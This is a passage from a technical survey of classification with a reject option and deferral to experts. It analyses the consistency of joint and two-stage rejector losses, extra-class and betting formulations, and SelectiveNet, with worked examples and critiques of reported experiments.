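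The double hinge baseline was also at a disadvantage because its predictor's norm was capped at the fixed value 1 − c, whereas Bartlett and Wegkamp had let the designer choose the cap. The baseline was also slow to train. On 10,000 photographs of boats and horses, its training did not finish, while joint boosting ran successfully.

The fairest comparisons with two-step boosting are on the cod, skin and banknote datasets, where that method rejected at most 13% of cases. Joint boosting lowered the loss by 0.016 on cod and 0.024 on skin, but the two-step method was slightly better on banknote. Both gains are smaller than the larger of the two methods' standard deviations across the five splits, which is about 0.03 on each dataset.

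## A separate rejector for many classes

With two classes, the exponential loss from boosting leads to the Bayes-optimal decisions if the designer sets its constants correctly. With more than two classes, the predictor h gives every class y a score h(x, y) and picks the class with the highest score, while the rejector r still outputs a single number. Ni and colleagues extended the joint losses to this setting and found that no choice of constants made the obvious extensions consistent.

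### Why the two-class loss stops working

The natural extension compares the true class y with every other class y′:

Σ exp(α(h(x, y′) − h(x, y) + r(x))) + c·exp(−β·r(x))

The sum runs over all y′ other than y. With two classes, this is the boosting loss again. With more than two classes, if h has the best possible scores at x, the expected value of the sum is exp(α·r(x)) times S, where S is the sum of √(p·p′) over all ordered pairs of different classes with probabilities p and p′. The best r(x) is positive exactly when S is below cβ/α.

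Chow's rule uses only the highest class probability, but S also depends on the others. S is 0.98 for class probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and 1.79 for 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The conditional risk is 0.4 in both cases, so at c = 0.4 both lie on the border between accepting and rejecting. Putting the border there in both cases would require cβ/α to equal both 0.98 and 1.79, which is impossible.

For n classes, Ni and colleagues show that the required value of β/α depends on how the probability outside the most likely class is spread. If a single class holds all of it, the value is 2√((1 − c)/c), as with two classes. If it is spread evenly over the other classes, the value is (n − 2) + 2√((n − 1)(1 − c)/c). The two values agree only for n = 2. With ten classes and c = 0.25, they are 3.46 and 18.4. A model trained with the lower value rejects some cases it should accept, and one trained with the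 higher value accepts some it should reject.

They tested both settings on synthetic data with eight classes, using logistic functions in place of the exponentials. With 10,000 training cases per class and c = 0.2, the setting that should accept too much rejected nothing. They also trained an ordinary network with cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class) and rejected when its highest class probability was at most 1 − c. At c = 0.2, this network rejected 28.3% of cases and came closest to the lowest possible loss. The setting that should reject too much did reject more than the cross-entropy network at c = 0.05 (46.4% against 33.9%) and at c = 0.4 (28.8% against 17.3%), but it rejected slightly less at c = 0.2.

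On five standard datasets, the cross-entropy network matched or beat the joint methods. On the yeast dataset, which has ten classes and 1,000 training cases, the joint methods rejected every test case even at c = 0.4, while the cross-entropy network still classified some, with 76.6% accuracy. The network's excess rejection loss is also guaranteed to be at most √(2 × its excess cross-entropy), with both excesses measured relative to the best unrestricted functions.

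Ni and colleagues did not prove that joint training with a separate rejector was impossible, and left open whether any consistent loss existed.

### A condition on the base loss

Mao and colleagues answered the question in 2023 with a loss in product form:

ℓ(h, x, y)·exp(α·r(x)) + Ψ(c)·exp(−β·r(x))

Here ℓ is a base loss for ordinary classification and Ψ is a non-decreasing function of the rejection cost. A large r(x) increases the weight of the prediction loss, and a very negative r(x) increases the penalty for rejecting.

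Let m(x) be the lowest expected base loss that any scores can achieve at x. Setting the derivative with respect to r(x) to zero shows that the best r(x) is positive exactly when α·m(x) is below β·Ψ(c). Chow's rule accepts when 1 minus the highest class probability is below c. For the two rules to agree, m(x) must satisfy

m(x) = (β/α)·Ψ(1 − highest class probability at x)

So the lowest achievable base loss must depend only on the highest class probability. Mao and colleagues prove that if this condition fails, no consistency bound holds. For a single fixed c, their proof requires the equation only where the highest probability is 1 − c, which is why the boosting loss could work with a ratio β/α that changes with c. With two classes the condition is easy to meet, because the highest probability determines the other one.

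Cross-entropy fails the condition with three or more classes. Its lowest expected value at x is the entropy of the class probabilities. In natural logarithms, this is 0.67 for probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and 0.95 for 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, although the largest probability is the same. Using cross-entropy in the product would therefore train the model to reject on entropy, the shortcut shown earlier to disagree with Chow's rule for three classes.

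### Three losses that satisfy it

Three known base losses meet the condition, and Mao and colleagues prove a consistency bound for each. In the table, s is the probability that the network gives to the true class, and the margin is the true class's score minus the highest other score. Each bound applies when the excess surrogate loss t is small.

| Base loss | Value for true class y | Lowest expected value when the highest class probability is 0.6 | Bound on the excess rejection loss |
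|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 1 − s | 0.4 | 2n√t |
| Constrained hinge | sum of max(0, 1 + h(x, y′)) over y′ ≠ y, with scores that add up to 0 | 0.4n | 2√(nt) |
| Margin loss | 1 − margin, cut off at 0 and 1 | 0.4 | 2√t |

The values in the third column don't depend on how the remaining 0.4 is divided. With α = β, the right choice is Ψ(c) = c for mean absolute error and the margin loss, and Ψ(c) = nc for the constrained hinge.

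All three are awkward to train with. The margin loss isn't convex, and it is flat for every misclassified case. The constrained hinge needs scores that add up to zero, which doesn't fit the usual softmax output of neural networks. Mean absolute error fits softmax, but it gives a weak training signal when the network is badly wrong. Its slope with respect to the true class's score has size s(1 − s), where s is the softmax probability of that class, compared with 1 − s for cross-entropy. An untrained network with 100 classes has s near 0.01, so the slope is about 0.01 for mean absolute error and 0.99 for cross-entropy.

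Mean absolute error also has the loosest bound. With ten classes and an excess surrogate loss of 0.0001, the bound on the excess rejection loss is 0.2. With 100 classes it is 2, which is uninformative because the rejection loss cannot exceed 1.

### What the bound covers when the predictor is limited

The bounds also apply to some limited function classes, including linear functions and neural networks, but they then contain an extra term on each side:

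excess rejection loss + M ≤ Γ(excess surrogate loss + M′)

Γ is the bound in the table, and both excesses are now relative to the best pair in the chosen classes. M and M′ are the minimizability gaps of the rejection loss and the surrogate. A gap is the lowest average loss in the class minus the average loss from choosing the best function separately at each input. In the earlier example with four inputs, the best pair with a threshold predictor had a rejection loss of 0.22 at c = 0.4. Choosing the best prediction separately at each input would give 0.17, so M is 0.05.

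The gaps vanish for unrestricted functions and when the classes contain the Bayes-optimal pair. Otherwise M′ can be positive, in which case the bound does not guarantee that a pair that minimises the surrogate exactly has the lowest rejection loss in the class. The bound is weakest when the predictor's class lacks the Bayes-optimal predictor, which is also when joint training has its main advantage over two-stage training.

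The four-input example shows that this can happen. At c = 0.2, fitting the predictor first gave a rejection loss of 0.14, and the best threshold predictor with its best rejector gave 0.12. Suppose joint training uses the product loss with mean absolute error, α = β, a linear score and an unrestricted r. For a given h, the best r makes the expected loss at x equal to 2√(c·e(x)), where e(x) is the expected mean absolute error at x. For a steep line, e(x) is nearly equal to the conditional risk. The average surrogate loss is then 0.415 for a boundary between inputs 3 and 4, and 0.431 for a boundary between 1 and 2. No other line gets below 0.415. Joint training therefore chooses the boundary between 3 and 4 and rejects inputs 2 and 3, which gives a rejection loss of 0.14, the same as two-stage training.

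The product reduces the weight of rejected cases but doesn't remove them. Moving the boundary to the better position raises the conditional risk at input 3 from 0.3 to 0.7. The model rejects this input either way, so this increase doesn't affect the rejection loss, but it still raises the surrogate loss.

### Fitting the rejector second

Mao and colleagues also analyse two-stage training, which avoids the awkward base losses. The designer fits h with cross-entropy, as in ordinary classification, then keeps h fixed and chooses r to minimise the average of

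1{h(x) ≠ y}·exp(r(x)) + c·exp(−r(x))

This is a weighted binary classification problem. Every case counts towards acceptance with weight c, and every mistake also counts towards rejection with weight 1. If h makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 cases and c is 0.05, acceptance and rejection each have a total weight of 500. The loss is convex in r(x), and its minimiser is r(x) = ½ ln(c/ρ(x)), where ρ(x) is the conditional risk of h. The minimiser is positive, so x is accepted, when ρ(x) is below c, as Chow's rule requires for a fixed predictor. A logistic function can replace the exponential.

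The mistakes used to train the rejector should come from data that h was not trained on. A large network may classify nearly all its training cases correctly, which would leave the rejector almost no errors to learn from.

Replacing the error indicator 1{h(x) ≠ y} with the cross-entropy from the first stage can break the guarantee, because r would then compare c with the expected cross-entropy instead of the error probability. Suppose h outputs the true probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and c is 0.45. The error probability is 0.4, so the model should accept. The expected cross-entropy is 0.95, so a rejector trained on it would reject. Rescaling c would not help, since the two quantities rank cases differently. The indicator does not make optimisation difficult here, because once h is fixed it is just 0 or 1 for each case.

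For unrestricted functions, the combined bound is

excess rejection loss ≤ Γ₁(excess loss of h in stage one) + (1 + c)·Γ₂(excess loss of r in stage two / c)

Γ₁ and Γ₂ are the known bounds that convert each stage's excess surrogate loss into excess classification error. The proof splits the excess rejection loss into two parts. One comes from accepting or rejecting wrongly for the given h. The other comes from h being worse than the best predictor, and it can't exceed the excess error rate of h because rejection limits the loss at any x to c.

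Dividing by c weakens the bound when c is small. With the exponential function, Γ₂(t) is √(2t). At c = 0.05, an excess loss of 0.0001 in the second stage gives a term of 0.066, which is more than the loss of 0.05 from rejecting everything.

Mao and colleagues write that with enough data, joint and two-stage training converge to the same best pair. This holds when the minimizability gaps are zero. With a limited predictor, the bound has gap terms here too. In the four-input example, two-stage training stays at 0.14 with any amount of data.

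### Realizable consistency

Another guarantee, realizable consistency, applies to limited function classes, but only when some predictor and rejector in those classes together achieve zero rejection loss. A surrogate is realizable consistent if, in every such case, minimising it over those classes also gives zero rejection loss. Ordinary consistency covers every distribution but assumes unrestricted functions, so a surrogate can have either property without the other.

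Mozannar and colleagues showed in their work on deferral that the usual losses, which treat rejection as an extra class, are not realizable consistent. They proposed a loss that is, but could not determine whether it was also consistent in the ordinary sense, and asked for a loss with both properties. Mao and colleagues proved that their joint and two-stage losses have both when rejection has a fixed cost and the function classes are closed under scaling, meaning that multiplying a function by a constant gives another member of the class. For the joint loss, the proof takes a predictor and rejector with zero rejection loss and multiplies their scores by larger and larger numbers, which makes the surrogate loss tend to zero. Since the surrogate is never below the rejection loss, any pair that brings the surrogate to zero also has zero rejection loss.

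With a fixed positive c, however, the rejection loss can be zero only if h is always right and the model never rejects. The result then reduces to a statement about ordinary classification. The definition also allows the cost to vary with x, and the proofs assume that it is zero wherever the perfect pair rejects. The proof for two-stage training also assumes that if the cost is zero for any x, the model can reject every case at zero cost.

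Realizable consistency is more useful in deferral, because deferring incurs no loss on the cases the expert gets right. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, point out that two-stage losses lack this property in deferral. A predictor trained first must also fit the cases the expert could handle, so a limited predictor may make errors on the others. Mao, Mohri and Zhong also prove that the loss proposed by Mozannar and colleagues is consistent in both senses, which answers the original question for deferral. That loss isn't convex, though, and Mozannar and colleagues left the conditions under which training can find its minimum to future work.

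Mao's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, brings these results together. It treats rejection as deferral to a single expert with a constant cost, and covers both separate rejectors and losses with an extra class. It then extends joint and two-stage training to regression and to several experts, where the model must also choose which expert receives a case. For two-stage training with several experts, Mao again proves realizable consistency only for constant costs.

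### The 2023 image experiments

Mao and colleagues compared their two methods with two losses that use an extra class. One is based on cross-entropy and the other on generalised cross-entropy, which lies between cross-entropy and mean absolute error. They used three sets of small images: SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 (ten classes of objects) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). The joint method used mean absolute error. Every figure is the average rejection loss over three runs, except in the last row, which gives c.

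| Method | SVHN, c = 0.03 | CIFAR-10, c = 0.05 | CIFAR-100, c = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class, cross-entropy | 1.61% | 4.48% | 10.40% |
| Extra class, generalised cross-entropy | 2.16% | 3.62% | 14.99% |
| Separate rejector, joint | 2.22% | 3.64% | 14.99% |
| Separate rejector, two-stage | 0.94% | 3.31% | 9.23% |
| Reject everything | 3.00% | 5.00% | 15.00% |

Two-stage training had the lowest loss on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, two methods had a loss of 14.99%, with a standard deviation of 0.01 points. Rejecting every image would give 15.00%, so both almost certainly rejected practically everything. If they had accepted many images, both would have had to happen to have an error rate of almost exactly 15% on them. The likely cause of the rejections is that mean absolute error and, to a lesser degree, generalised cross-entropy give a weak training signal with 100 classes.

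The comparison therefore gives little evidence about the order of training. The joint method used mean absolute error and the two-stage method used cross-entropy, so the difference may come entirely from how easy the losses are to minimise. Mao and colleagues also explain their result this way.

They also report coverage and selective risk for CIFAR-10. The two-stage method rejected 22.8% of images and had an error rate of 2.69% on the rest, while the joint method rejected 17.2% and had an error rate of 3.54%. These figures imply losses of 3.22% and 3.79%, which differ slightly from the 3.31% and 3.64% in the table but rank the two methods in the same order.

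The experiment did not include a confidence threshold as a baseline, because earlier work had found thresholds inferior to losses with an extra class. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv applied a simple threshold to a CIFAR-10 network and obtained a selective risk of 0.92% at a coverage of 78.6%. At c = 0.05, this is a rejection loss of 1.79%, compared with 3.31% for the two-stage method at about the same coverage. The networks and training procedures differ, and Geifman and El-Yaniv tested on only half of the test images. Even so, a difference this large makes it doubtful that the learned rejectors were better than a threshold on the network's own confidence.

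### A rejector for a fixed language model

Sometimes two-stage training is the only practical option. *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (Mohri, Andor and colleagues, 2024) studies a language model that rewrites a sentence from an article so that it makes sense on its own. A sentence can have many correct rewrites, but the training data contain only one or a few of them. Joint training would require judging the outputs of every predictor it tries, and the training data can't be used to tell whether a new rewrite is correct. If the predictor is fixed, people can label each of its outputs right or wrong, though the labels are useful only for that predictor.

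The rejector reads both the original text and the rewrite. Its training loss is

exp((α/2)(r − a)) + c·exp(−β·r)

where a is +1 for a correct rewrite and −1 for a wrong one. Unlike the loss with the error indicator, this one gives correct outputs some weight towards rejection: 0.14 at α = 4, compared with 7.39 for wrong outputs. The constant β corrects for this. The loss has its minimum on the right side of zero if 2βc/α = c·exp(α/2) + (1 − c)·exp(−α/2), which gives β = 18.4 for α = 4 and c = 0.07. The number of possible rewrites doesn't matter, because the rejector's problem has only two classes, right and wrong. For unrestricted rejectors, Mohri and colleagues prove a bound that at these values is about 0.71 times the square root of the excess surrogate loss.

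To test the method, Mohri and colleagues labelled 2,000 rewrites by hand, of which 11% were wrong. They trained on 1,500 and evaluated on the other 500, using four splits. At c = 0.07, the rejector lowered the error rate to 5.1% at a coverage of 90.6%. A perfect rejector could have reached 93.6% coverage at a 5% error rate. They also trained the same kind of model with cross-entropy to recognise correct rewrites and set a threshold afterwards. Its coverage was only about 64.4% at the same error rate.

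Part of this advantage may come from the baseline's scoring method, which used the raw score for the answer "yes" and ignored the score for "no", so its ranking could differ from a ranking by probability. The error rates also depend on how Mohri and colleagues labelled the rewrites. They counted another 38% as correct even though these relied on information found only in the article's title. If they had counted them as wrong, 49% of the rewrites would have been errors before any rejection.

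## Rejection as an extra class

With more than two classes, cross-entropy can't be the base loss if a separate rejector is trained jointly with the predictor. Another design drops the separate rejector and gives a network for n classes one more output, "reject". A softmax turns the n + 1 scores into outputs that add up to 1. The model rejects a case when the reject output is at least as large as every class output, and otherwise predicts the class with the largest output.

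### Deriving the loss

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived a loss for this network from the costs of its possible answers. If the true class is y, answering y costs 0, answering any other class costs 1, and rejecting costs c. Subtracting each cost from the highest one gives a weight of 1 for the true class, 0 for the other classes and 1 − c for rejection. Each weight then multiplies the negative logarithm of the matching output:

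loss = −log p(y) − (1 − c) log p(reject)

No training case has the label "reject", so the second term pushes the reject output up on every case, more strongly when the penalty for rejecting is low.

If η_k is the true probability of class k at x, the expected loss there is

−Σ η_k log p(k) − (1 − c) log p(reject)

For outputs that add up to 1, such a sum is smallest when each output is proportional to its weight. The weights add up to 2 − c, so the minimiser is

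p(k) = η_k/(2 − c) and p(reject) = (1 − c)/(2 − c)

The reject output is therefore at least as large as every class output exactly when the highest class probability is at most 1 − c, which is Chow's rule. At c = 0.2, for example:

| Class probabilities | Class outputs | Reject output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.33 and 0.22 | 0.44 | reject |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 and 0.06 | 0.44 | predict the first class |

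The loss is convex in the scores and consistent for any number of classes.

### The predictor still has to fit the rejected cases

The ideal reject output is the same for every input, 0.44 in the table. Write q for the reject output and s(k) = p(k)/(1 − q) for the class outputs rescaled to add up to 1. The loss then splits into

−log s(y) − log(1 − q) − (1 − c) log q

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The other two don't involve the label, and they are lowest at q = (1 − c)/(2 − c). A network flexible enough to hold q at this value therefore learns the same class probabilities as one without a reject option, and rejects when the highest of them is at most 1 − c. When c is constant and the network is this flexible, training with this loss amounts to ordinary training followed by a confidence threshold. It doesn't let the predictor ignore cases that the model will reject, which was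 the purpose of joint training.

In practice the two can still differ, because a trained network only approximates the ideal outputs. The outputs sum to one, so a reject output of one half or more always leads to rejection. At c = 0.05 the ideal reject output is 0.487, so overestimating it by 0.013 is enough to reject a case whose class is certain. At c = 0.3 the ideal value is 0.412, which leaves more room for error. This may partly explain why *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) found that the loss rejected more cases than other methods.

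### Building the loss from other multi-class losses

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Consistent Multi-Class Classification with Rejection to be Compatible with Arbitrary Losses*, showed that losses other than cross-entropy also work. Suppose 100 training cases have the same x, with 60 from one class and 40 from another. At c = 0.2, the method adds 80 copies labelled "reject". An ordinary classifier trained on all 180 would pick "reject", the most common label. If 90 of the original cases came from the first class, it would pick that class instead.

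In general, every case gets a copy labelled "reject" with weight 1 − c. The error rate on the enlarged data, multiplied by 2 − c, equals the rejection loss plus the constant 1 − c, so the same model minimises both. The copies needn't exist, since the designer can add their loss directly:

Φ(scores, y) + (1 − c) Φ(scores, reject)

Here Φ is any loss for n + 1 classes. Cao and colleagues prove that the sum is consistent for rejection whenever Φ is consistent for ordinary classification. The sum is Mozannar and Sontag's loss when Φ is cross-entropy.

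In their experiments, Cao and colleagues used generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p^γ)/γ, with γ = 0.7. Minimising this loss raises each ideal output to the power 1/(1 − γ), about 3.3, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The outputs 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44 become 0.26, 0.07 and 0.67. The decision stays the same, but the wider gap between the options makes a small error less likely to change it. At c = 0.05, this version rejected 35% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, while the cross-entropy version rejected 45% and had a higher rejection loss. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, both versions rejected about 50%, so wider gaps don't always reduce rejection.

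### One yes-or-no question per class

Chow's rule doesn't require exact class probabilities. At c = 0.2 the model has to know whether a class has a probability above 0.8, but it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. Charoenphakdee and colleagues use this to replace the problem with n binary ones. For each class k, a score g_k should be positive when η_k exceeds 1 − c and negative otherwise. The loss for a case of class y is

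c·φ(g_y) + (1 − c) Σ φ(−g_k), summed over all k other than y

where φ is a loss for binary classification. Missing the true class has weight c, and saying yes to a wrong class has weight 1 − c. Saying yes to class k therefore has the lower expected cost when (1 − η_k)(1 − c) < η_k·c, which simplifies to η_k > 1 − c.

The model answers when exactly one score is positive and rejects otherwise. With c below one half, two classes can't both have a probability above 1 − c, so two positive scores can only come from estimation error. For larger c, the rule can reject even when answering has a lower risk. At c = 0.6 and class probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, two scores should be positive and the model rejects, although answering has a conditional risk of 0.55, compared with 0.6 for rejecting. The extra-class losses don't have this limitation.

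This method needs no reject output or probability estimates, and it is consistent exactly when φ is consistent for ordinary binary classification. Even the hinge loss works, and with it the excess rejection loss is at most the excess surrogate loss. The designer can also choose φ to suit the data. When Charoenphakdee and colleagues gave a quarter of the training cases wrong labels, the method with a bounded, S-shaped φ did better than the other methods in most of their tests.

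### The betting argument

*Deep Gamblers* (2019) gets n + 1 outputs by treating the network as a gambler who bets a share p(k) of the money on each class k and keeps the share p(reject). A bet on the true class y pays o times the stake, so the gambler ends up with o·p(y) + p(reject). The training loss is the negative logarithm of this amount. When p(reject) = 0, the loss is cross-entropy minus the constant log o.

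The payoff o replaces the rejection cost. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a rule that accepts a case when o times the largest class output exceeds the reject output. For payoffs below 2, the strategy with the lowest expected loss bets on at most one class, and under that strategy the rule accepts when the highest class probability is above 2/(o + 1). A payoff of 1.5 gives Chow's rule for c = 0.2. At this payoff, if the class probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the gambler bets 0.7 on the first class and keeps 0.3, so the model answers. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, the gambler keeps everything, so the model rejects.

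With higher payoffs, the reject output can rank cases in the wrong order. At o = 2.5 and class probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the gambler does best by betting half the money on each of the first two classes. This returns 1.25 times the money whichever of the two is correct, so the gambler keeps nothing back. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the gambler keeps back 0.67 of the money. A threshold on the reject output would therefore reject the second case before the first, although the chance of error is 0.5 in the first case and only 0.4 in the second.

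### One scoring function or two

Any predictor with class scores and a separate rejector r can be rewritten as a single scoring function that keeps the class scores and adds a reject score, equal to the highest class score minus r(x). The reject score equals or exceeds the highest class score exactly when r(x) is zero or negative. For example, if the class scores are 2.0 and 0.5 and r(x) = −0.3, the reject score is 2.0 + 0.3 = 2.3, so the model rejects.

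Mao and colleagues point out that this may require a richer function class. The highest of several linear scores has a kink wherever the top-scoring class changes, so the new reject score usually isn't linear even if the class scores and r are.

In their counterexample, the inputs are spread evenly over the unit ball. Where a linear function f_abs is zero or negative, the two classes are equally likely, and the correct decision is to reject. Elsewhere, the sign of a second linear function, f_pred, determines the class. A linear predictor h = f_pred and a linear rejector r = f_abs solve this perfectly. The extra-class model has the linear scores f₁, −f₁ and f₂, so it rejects where f₂(x) ≥ |f₁(x)|. To predict the right classes, f₁ must equal f_pred. The rejection region is then a wedge with its corner on the line between the classes, whereas the correct region has a straight edge.

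Suppose the ball is a flat disc, f_pred is the horizontal coordinate x₁, f_abs is the vertical coordinate x₂, and c = 0.2. The best pair rejects the lower half, so its rejection loss is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An extra-class model with the scores x₁, −x₁ and −x₂ rejects a quarter of the disc and predicts at chance on another quarter, so its loss is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.175.

But the counterexample also requires every linear function to have a weight vector of length 1. Without this restriction, multiplying the reject score by 10 widens the wedge from 90 to about 169 degrees and lowers the loss to 0.110, and multiplying it by 100 lowers the loss to 0.101. Linear scores can't match the best pair exactly, but they can come arbitrarily close unless training penalises large weights.

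Linear extra-class models can also reject a strip between two classes, which a linear rejector can't do. In the earlier example with four inputs and c = 0.2, the extra-class model can answer at inputs 1 and 4 and reject the two in between, for a loss of 0.14. The best linear predictor and linear rejector answer at inputs 1 and 2 and reject the rest, for a loss of 0.15. Neither design is more general when all functions are linear.

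For deep networks, the difference matters little. A few extra units can compute the highest of several scores, so a slightly larger network can represent the rewritten reject score exactly. On CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert, Mozannar and Sontag observed "identical results" from a shared network with 11 outputs and from separate networks for the classes and the reject score.

### When an expert takes the rejected cases

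The rejection cost may depend on the input. If the designer knows it, c(x) can simply replace c in the loss, and Cao and colleagues prove that their method remains consistent. In deferral the cost is the expert's probability of error, which the model has to learn. Mozannar and Sontag designed their loss for this setting:

−log p(y) − 1{expert is right} · log p(defer)

The training data must include the expert's answers. If the expert is right with probability a(x), the ideal outputs are η_k/(1 + a(x)) for class k and a(x)/(1 + a(x)) for deferring. The model defers when a(x) is at least the highest class probability, which is Chow's rule with c(x) = 1 − a(x). If the class probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, it defers to an expert who is right 90% of the time on such cases but not to one who is right 55% of the time.

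The extra output now has something to learn, since its ideal value changes with x. The predictor still has to fit every case, though, including those the expert gets right. Mozannar and Sontag tested this loss by pairing linear models with a simulated expert who was good at one of two groups of cases. The model did no better than separate models of the predictor's and the expert's confidence. They then dropped the first term of the loss on every case the expert got right, so that the predictor only had to fit the others. Over 200 trials, the combined accuracy of model and expert was on average 6.4 percentage points higher than with the separate models. The changed loss is no longer consistent, but consistency is only a guarantee for unrestricted predictors, and the linear models were limited.

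With larger networks, the extra output helped when data were scarce. On CIFAR-10, with 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five of the ten classes, the model and expert together reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separate confidence models. Mozannar and Sontag attribute the gain to training one network instead of two. Every image in this test came with an expert's answer, which removes the main advantage that Charusaie and colleagues found for two-stage training.

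Researchers have since extended the loss to several experts, but *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that these versions, like the original, are not realizable consistent. The loss also has a known calibration problem. The ratio p(defer)/(1 − p(defer)) should equal the expert's accuracy, but the softmax doesn't keep it below 1, so a p(defer) of 0.6 would imply an accuracy of 150%.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) lets the expert's accuracy change over time as well. It cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The method keeps the loss but computes the scores with a recurrent network, which also receives the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. In tests with simulated experts on photographs, chest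 X-rays and hate speech, it was more accurate than a model trained with the same loss but without information about time. In use, the system can only check the expert on the cases it defers, so its estimate of the expert's accuracy may be out of date after a long run without deferrals.

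## Deep networks trained for a coverage level or a whole risk–coverage curve

The joint losses for separate rejectors and extra classes all contain the rejection cost c. A user with a coverage target would have to train networks at several values of c and keep the one whose coverage is closest to the target. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) instead puts the coverage target into the training objective of a deep network.

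One argument for joint training compares two students preparing for an exam. The exam has ten questions, each on a different topic, and students may choose any five to answer. One student studies only the five easiest topics, and the other studies all ten. Because study time is limited, the first should get the higher grade. Limited capacity plays the same role for a network, and it is also the condition under which joint training can beat two-stage training in theory.

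### One network with three heads

The first layers of SelectiveNet turn an input into a list of features. Three small output parts, called heads, share these features:

- The prediction head outputs h(x).
- The selection head computes r(x) and squeezes it into a number g(x) between 0 and 1. The network accepts x when g(x) is above one half, which is the same as r(x) > 0.
- The auxiliary head makes a second prediction h′(x) of the same target. It has a role only in training.

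For m training cases, the soft coverage φ is the average of g(xᵢ). The soft selective risk R is the average loss of h with each case weighted by g(xᵢ):

R = Σᵢ g(xᵢ)·ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) / Σᵢ g(xᵢ)

If ω is the coverage target, training minimises

α·[ R + λ·max(0, ω − φ)² ] + (1 − α)·(average loss of h′ on all cases)

The squared term penalises coverage below the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv set λ to 32 and α to 0.5.

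The derivative with respect to g(xᵢ) shows that, while coverage is below the target, training raises g(xᵢ) if the loss on case i is below R + 2λφ(ω − φ) and lowers it otherwise. In the earlier patient example, a coverage floor of 0.9 required a threshold of 0.40. With λ = 32, the penalty produces that threshold when coverage is about 0.895, so the trained model would fall half a percentage point short of its target.

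A classifier has to be trained with a smooth surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, so the selection head learns to rank cases by expected cross-entropy. With three or more classes, as shown earlier, this ranking can differ from a ranking by probability of error.

### Why the third head is there

Early in training, the network has no good features, so which cases have a low loss is largely chance. The selection head favours those cases, the prediction head then learns mostly from them, and their loss falls further. Geifman and El-Yaniv say that without the auxiliary head the network would overfit to the wrong part of the training set. They call this head essential but give no results without it.

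The auxiliary head makes the shared layers fit every case throughout training. This removes some of the intended benefit of joint training, because half of the objective still depends on how well the shared layers fit cases that the network will reject. Only the prediction head, a single layer, can be fitted without regard to those cases.

### Resetting the threshold

A network trained for a certain coverage doesn't have exactly that coverage on new data. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, networks trained for coverages of 70%, 80% and 95% accepted 77.3%, 82.6% and 91.0% of the test images. An ordinary network with a threshold on its highest class probability missed its target by more when Geifman and El-Yaniv chose the threshold on the training images. With a target of 70%, it accepted only 60.2% of the test images, probably because a network is more confident on images it was trained on.

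After training, they therefore replace the threshold of one half with one that gives the target coverage on unlabelled held-out cases. With 5,000 such cases, the true coverage is within 1.9 percentage points of the target with 95% probability. If the held-out cases are taken from the training data, the network has fewer cases to learn from. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* notes that such a split can also add randomness to both the classifier and the selection rule.

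### The 2019 results

The main comparison used VGG-16, an image network from 2014, on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network had the same shared layers and rejected images by its highest class probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv also applied networks trained for one coverage at other coverages, by moving the threshold. The table gives selective risk in percent:

| Network | At coverage 0.70 | At coverage 0.80 | At coverage 0.90 |
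|---|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet trained for 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 2.65 |
| SelectiveNet trained for 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 2.40 |
| SelectiveNet trained for 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 2.43 |
| Ordinary network | 0.42 | 1.05 | 2.89 |

When each SelectiveNet was tested at its own target coverage, its selective risk was 16% to 24% lower than the ordinary network's at these three coverages. For 10,000 images, this is about 41 fewer errors at a coverage of 0.90 and 7 fewer at 0.70. On a set of cat and dog pictures, the risk at 0.80 fell from 0.68% to 0.35%. On the SVHN house numbers, it fell from 0.61% to 0.53% at 0.80 but did not improve at 0.95. A slower baseline, which runs the network 100 times with random units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary, did about as well as the ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. At the time, SelectiveNet's results were the best published for deep selective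 classification. Geifman and El-Yaniv also tested one regression dataset.

They read the table as evidence that SelectiveNet optimises the risk at the coverage it is trained for. The figures support this only weakly. They tested five coverages, and at four of them the lowest risk came from a network trained for a different coverage, though usually by a margin within the variation between runs. At a coverage of 0.90, even the network trained for 0.70 beat the ordinary one, so most of the gain doesn't come from specialising in one coverage level. The clearest sign of specialisation is at 0.70, where the network trained for 0.90 did worse than the ordinary network.

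### Discarding the selection head

The 2019 comparison doesn't show whether the gains came from a better predictor or a better rejector. It lists the same 6.79% error at full coverage for every method, so readers can't tell how accurate a SelectiveNet would be if it made a prediction for every input.

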